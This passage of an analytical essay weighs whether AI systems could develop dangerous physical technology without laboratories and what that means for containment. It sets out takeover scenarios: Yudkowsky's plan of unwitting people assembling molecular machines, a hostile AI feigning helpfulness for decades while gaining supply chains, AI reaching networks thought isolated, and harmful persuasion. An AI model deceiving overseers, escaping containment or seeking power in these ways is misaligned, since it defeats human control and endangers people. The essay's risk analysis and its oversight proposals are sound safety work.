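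His best argument is that most progress in biology depends on a small number of new tools, and that people have been slow to invent them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a way to edit genes. PCR is an even better example. Kary Mullis developed it in the 1980s from ingredients that other people already used, and Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described something very similar in 1971 without taking it further. Krauss estimates that PCR cost a few hundred dollars to develop, and most of the ten great tools he lists cost less than $1,000 in today's money, so lack of money clearly didn't delay them.

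But Krauss also found that their inventors developed them by building things and trying them out. Amodei doesn't deny this. The AI systems in his essay direct people and robots in laboratories, so his tenfold estimate assumes that others run experiments for them. Without laboratories, they would lose much of the advantage he describes, because inventing a quicker experiment doesn't help if nobody runs it.

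In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. The usual comparison is with electricity, since factory owners had electric motors for decades before they rearranged their factories to make good use of them. A new drug likewise needs trials, regulatory approval, manufacturing and doctors willing to prescribe it, and a better prediction of the molecule's shape does not by itself speed up any of these steps.

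They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This matches the contrast between AI's recent results in mathematics and in biology. However, their argument is mainly about how soon discoveries change the world, and a system could discover a great deal that nobody uses.

Kelly's argument shows that some questions have a minimum waiting time, but not how long it is or how many questions have one. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess. Both are more plausible than the idea that a clever enough system could do without experiments, or that faster thinking would make hardly any difference.

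### What today's record contains

Nobody can calculate what share of future results already follows from the existing record, partly because there is no sensible way to count results. If each of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers counts as much as a new drug, a system without a laboratory could soon produce most scientific results just by proving more theorems.

The share also depends on whether the system can keep reading newly published laboratory results or has to work with a fixed stock of data. The difference could be large. AcademicJobs, summarising another of Krauss's papers, reports that about half of major discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool that made them possible, whereas in the nineteenth century the gap averaged 30 years. If that pattern holds, many of the most valuable discoveries depend on recent measurements, and people make them quickly.

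Asking which kinds of result are within reach in each field is more useful than estimating an overall share. The table below is a judgement based on the cases in earlier sections. "Reachable" means a very capable system with the existing record and plenty of computing power could produce an answer reliable enough to act on. "Partly reachable" means it could greatly shorten the list of possibilities, but someone would still have to test those that remain. "Not reachable" means the answer depends mainly on measurements nobody has made. Better methods of calculation could move some entries closer to "reachable".

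| Field | Reachable without a laboratory | Partly reachable | Not reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Energies and shapes of small, ordinary molecules; general rules like Woodward and Hoffmann's; mistakes in published claims about new materials | Which predicted crystals will form; better catalysts of a well-studied type; superconductors that work by a known mechanism | How long a new catalyst mixture lasts in a factory; faults caused by unknown impurities; effects that no theory or data suggest |
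| Biology | Shapes of single proteins with many known relatives; overlooked connections between published findings; drug targets with strong support from human genetics | New uses for existing drugs; the effect of changing a gene in a well-studied type of cell; the effect of a small change in DNA | Whether a drug for a new target helps patients; how a little-studied cell responds to a new drug; living things and mechanisms that nobody has recorded |
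| Engineering | What physical law allows, such as which fuels can reach orbit; designs that stay well within tested limits; most errors in a chip's logic | New combinations of familiar parts, such as a Mars landing system; propellers and wings close to tested shapes | Uneven burning in a new type of large rocket engine; how an untested parachute behaves in a supersonic wind; the reliability of molecular machines built by untried reactions |

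## What does this mean for containing an AI system?

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, for example by denying it networks, equipment or laboratories. Many people find it reassuring because they assume that a system with no laboratory can't develop dangerous new physical technology. That reassurance rests on five premises:

1. Developing the technology takes new experiments.
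2. The system can't run them.
3. Nobody will run them for it.
4. The knowledge it needs isn't already in the existing record.
5. Serious harm requires new physical technology.

If the premise about harm is false, a system could be dangerous without inventing anything physical at all.

### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that a superintelligence with any reasonable channel to the outside world would not have much trouble becoming independent of human industry. In his example, it gets people who don't know what they are making to assemble simple molecular machines, which then build better ones. He calls this a lower bound on what it could do, because a real superintelligence might find an easier way.

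Yudkowsky accepts that trial and error can matter. One of his main worries is that people will need many attempts to make a superintelligence safe and will get only one. But he thinks a much smarter mind would need far less evidence than people do, and his example is the program that taught itself Go. The Go example is weak evidence about molecular machines, because a program can learn Go entirely inside a computer.

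A critic on an AI safety forum replied that a superintelligence may learn from much less data than people need, but it still needs some. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it, but nobody has a stock of well-studied parts for molecular machines. The critic also doubts that simulation could make up for this, because physicists know the relevant laws but can't calculate their consequences for anything so large.

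Yudkowsky answered that people who reasoned this way in 2008 told him even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold did it in 2020 and was far from a superintelligence. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for specially chosen proteins, which is easier because a designer can pick the ones that behave most predictably. Another reader argued similarly that a designer needs heavy computation only to simulate the basic parts, and can then treat each part as a simple component, as electronic engineers do with transistors.

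This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what computers will never predict. But AlphaFold needed an archive of measured structures, and no such archive exists for the machines Yudkowsky has in mind.

The disagreement is largely about how often an untested part works. In 2023, David Baker's group reported that 19% of the proteins it had designed to stick to a chosen target did so in the laboratory. BindCraft, a 2024 method, averaged about 46%. The table shows what different success rates would mean for a machine with ten new parts that each succeed or fail independently.

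| Chance that an untested part works | Chance that all ten work with no testing | Average tests needed to get ten working parts |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1 in 16 million | 53 |
| 46% | 1 in 2,400 | 22 |
| 95% | 60% | 11 |
| 99% | 90% | 10 |

Even modest testing helps enormously when the success rate is low, but hardly at all when it is very high. The improvement from 19% to 46% supports Yudkowsky's view that designers can get much better. But sticking to a target is a simple job, and ten parts that work separately may not work together. An unmeasured fact could also spoil every design, in which case thousands of parallel attempts wouldn't help. The historical evidence favours the critic for machines unlike anything people have built.

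### How long would the experiments take?

The blogger Nikita Sokolsky replied to Yudkowsky in *Contra EY* (2022) by looking at how long past inventions took. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But both projects built on decades of earlier work, and Sokolsky thinks molecular machines would be more like the first aeroplane. He counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, 40 from special relativity to the atomic bomb, and at least 30 for LED lighting.

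Sokolsky concludes that an AI system would need at least 30 years before it could do without people. Until then it would depend on human hands for its research and on human industry for its electricity and spare parts. Even a pencil requires loggers, miners, ships and railways. He doesn't think this makes AI safe in the long run. He expects that a hostile system could spend those decades being helpful while people gradually handed over their supply chains.

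The 30-year figure is hard to defend. Readers of *Contra EY* pointed out that some of the intervals include long periods when hardly anyone was working on the problem. One example is Sokolsky's 63-year interval for submarines, from 1800 to 1863. The intervals also depend on the starting point. The atomic bomb took six and a half years if we count from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Mass production is also a much higher standard than making a few working copies, which might be enough to do harm.

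The vaccine is his most useful example because it belongs on both of his lists. Moderna needed 45 days, but researchers had first made this kind of RNA in the laboratory 36 years earlier. An AI system starting work today already has the results of those 36 years. The key question is therefore whether a particular dangerous technology is now at the stage RNA vaccines had reached in 1984 or in 2020.

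Sometimes the published record is enough to design a weapon. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to try to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it, and experts told them the probable result. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nobody built it, and getting the nuclear material would have been much harder than producing the design. Governments have relied mostly on controlling the material, which works even when the knowledge is public.

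Yudkowsky has since given a fuller answer with Nate Soares in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that waiting for results would hold back even very fast minds, but argue that thinking can replace a lot of testing. A good reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. It may also build something that works whichever of its guesses is right.

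NTS-2, a forerunner of the GPS satellites, is a real example of that last idea. In 1977 some engineers still doubted that a satellite's clock would run fast by the amount Einstein's theories predicted, about 39 millionths of a second a day, so the builders of NTS-2 included a correction that they could switch on from the ground. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that the prediction was right to within 1%, and switched the correction on. This works very well for one doubtful point. With ten doubtful points and two possibilities for each, a design would have to allow for 1,024 combinations, and it would still fail if the truth was something nobody had thought of.

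The website's other examples are mixed. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept finding ways around bottlenecks, but they did so with better laboratory equipment. The website also says that Einstein waited eight years for a test of general relativity and that the wait delayed nothing. But the prediction he made eight years before the test, in 1911, was mistaken, so anyone who had relied on it without testing it would have been wrong.

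The need for experiments therefore probably means a delay, but nobody knows how long. A review of the book in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and security, lists whether a hostile AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The minimum delay depends on how many rounds of experiments have to follow one another:

delay = number of rounds × time for each round

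A hundred week-long rounds take nearly two years, and a hundred day-long rounds take a little over three months. Better reasoning can reduce the number of rounds, but manufacturing adds delays. Sokolsky quotes an engineer who says a computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go through a factory that already has all the right machines.

### Experiments that people can notice

Yudkowsky's forum critic thinks even a few years' delay would be valuable, because people could study systems smarter than themselves, fix the systems' faults and try again, instead of having to get everything right the first time. This assumes that the people in charge use the time well and that no other developer is less careful.

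A system that depends on experiments also depends on people or machines it doesn't control. The people who supply the materials, maintain the equipment and send back the results can ask questions or refuse. The forum critic adds that the experiments would be recognisable, because researchers can learn how a new kind of molecular machine behaves only by working with such machines or their parts. In discussion with readers, the critic suggested a worldwide warning system for the technologies an AI takeover would probably need.

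Large projects have been hard to hide in the past. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. But he knew what to look for. Most biological and chemical research has both good and bad uses, so an observer may see every step of a project and still not know what it is for. One reader objected that a very capable system might plan for many possible results and so need to go back and forth between planning and experiment much less than a human team. That would make watching for suspicious experiments less reliable.

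### Laboratories that take orders

Few laboratories will refuse to run experiments merely because an AI system designed them. Developers and scientists want laboratories to run them, because experiments now delay so much research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes laboratory automation as a way to remove that constraint.

In that project, GPT-5 worked with a robot laboratory owned by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* explains that the model and the laboratory together designed the experiments, ran them, analysed the data and proposed new hypotheses. They cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best previous method. R&D World puts the total at 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day.

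People were still involved, and they caught at least one error. When GPT-5 got access to new ingredients, it included so many that its recipe called for a negative amount of water. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, which they could do only by changing the recipe. Their job was to make the experiments work, so they fixed the problem. Someone whose job was to look for misuse would have needed different training and the authority to stop the work.

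One person would also struggle to check every experiment. At five minutes each, reviewing 200 a day would take nearly 17 hours. Reviewers would do better to approve the purpose and materials of a whole batch and use software to flag anything that doesn't fit.

Ginkgo's facility is a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, report that the first cloud laboratories opened in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. They warn that customer screening is limited and that many new companies know little about export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. They think a cloud laboratory would usually help with only certain steps of a weapons programme.

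*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out that someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots run it in another, which makes national rules awkward to apply. It describes proposals for cloud laboratories to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to set common security standards, as companies that make DNA to order already have.

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of the work than most robot laboratories do. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described it as a laboratory that runs its own instruments and serves several users at once. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents choose the materials, write the procedure, operate the machines and revise the plan. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and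 read it back correctly, which took 11,382 equipment operations (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). Nature published the work on 4 November 2026.

According to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still built and set up the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, similarly describes the field's AI agents as increasingly good at planning long projects and directing robots, but still struggling with delicate handwork, ambiguous physical results and unexpected faults.

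The premise that an AI system can't run experiments is still partly true, but it is getting weaker. It depends on what people choose to connect to the system. A cloud laboratory takes orders over the internet, so keeping a system away from laboratories now partly means keeping it off the internet. That can fail. During tests in 2026, AI systems that their developers thought were isolated reached outside networks.

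Robot laboratories do make oversight easier in one way, because every instruction passes through software that can record it or hold it for approval. AutoDNA already checks its instructions in a simulation before running them. Turner explains that this catches mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in the machine, but an experiment can pass the check and still be a bad idea. He wants someone to assess the purpose of each experiment before it starts. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that such a laboratory would need steps that require a person's permission and a way to pause running experiments.

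According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the main danger is joining knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical work in one automated system. Its recommendations include keeping these partly separate by restricting what an AI system can buy or make on its own, and requiring a person to authorise risky experiments. This seems the most useful lesson for containment. If a dangerous technology needs experiments, laboratories and suppliers are good places to stop it, but only if somebody there is responsible for checking.

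### Harm without a laboratory

None of this helps against harms that need no new physical technology. An AI system can test and improve software on the computer it is already using. The same goes for the mathematics of encryption, where AI systems found serious weaknesses in late 2026.

An AI system without a laboratory can still persuade people if it can talk to them. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The study used persuasion for a good purpose, but the same ability could be used to do harm. A system that talks to people can also see how they respond and try something else, so its conversations can serve as experiments.

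The two critics of Yudkowsky's scenario accept this. Both say that people could already cause a catastrophe with existing technology. They add that a hostile AI system would usually have a reason not to cause one, because it would lose the people who keep its computers running. That is somewhat reassuring if the system plans ahead and wants to survive, but the reason doesn't apply to a system that doesn't care what happens to it, or to a person using AI to do harm.

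The most direct way for an AI system to get around its lack of a laboratory is to advise people who have one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the safety devices on a robot can't stop an AI system from giving out harmful information. Limiting this risk means controlling what the system will explain and to whom.

How much such advice helps depends on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI systems have beaten experts on some computer-based tests, but that practical skill remains a substantial barrier in real laboratories. The eight-week trial with beginners, in which language models made no clear difference to how many people finished, fits that conclusion. But a lack of skill holds beginners back more than anyone else. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that AI doesn't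 lower the barriers equally for everyone. A trained team with its own equipment could probably make much better use of a good idea, and denying the AI system a laboratory wouldn't prevent that.
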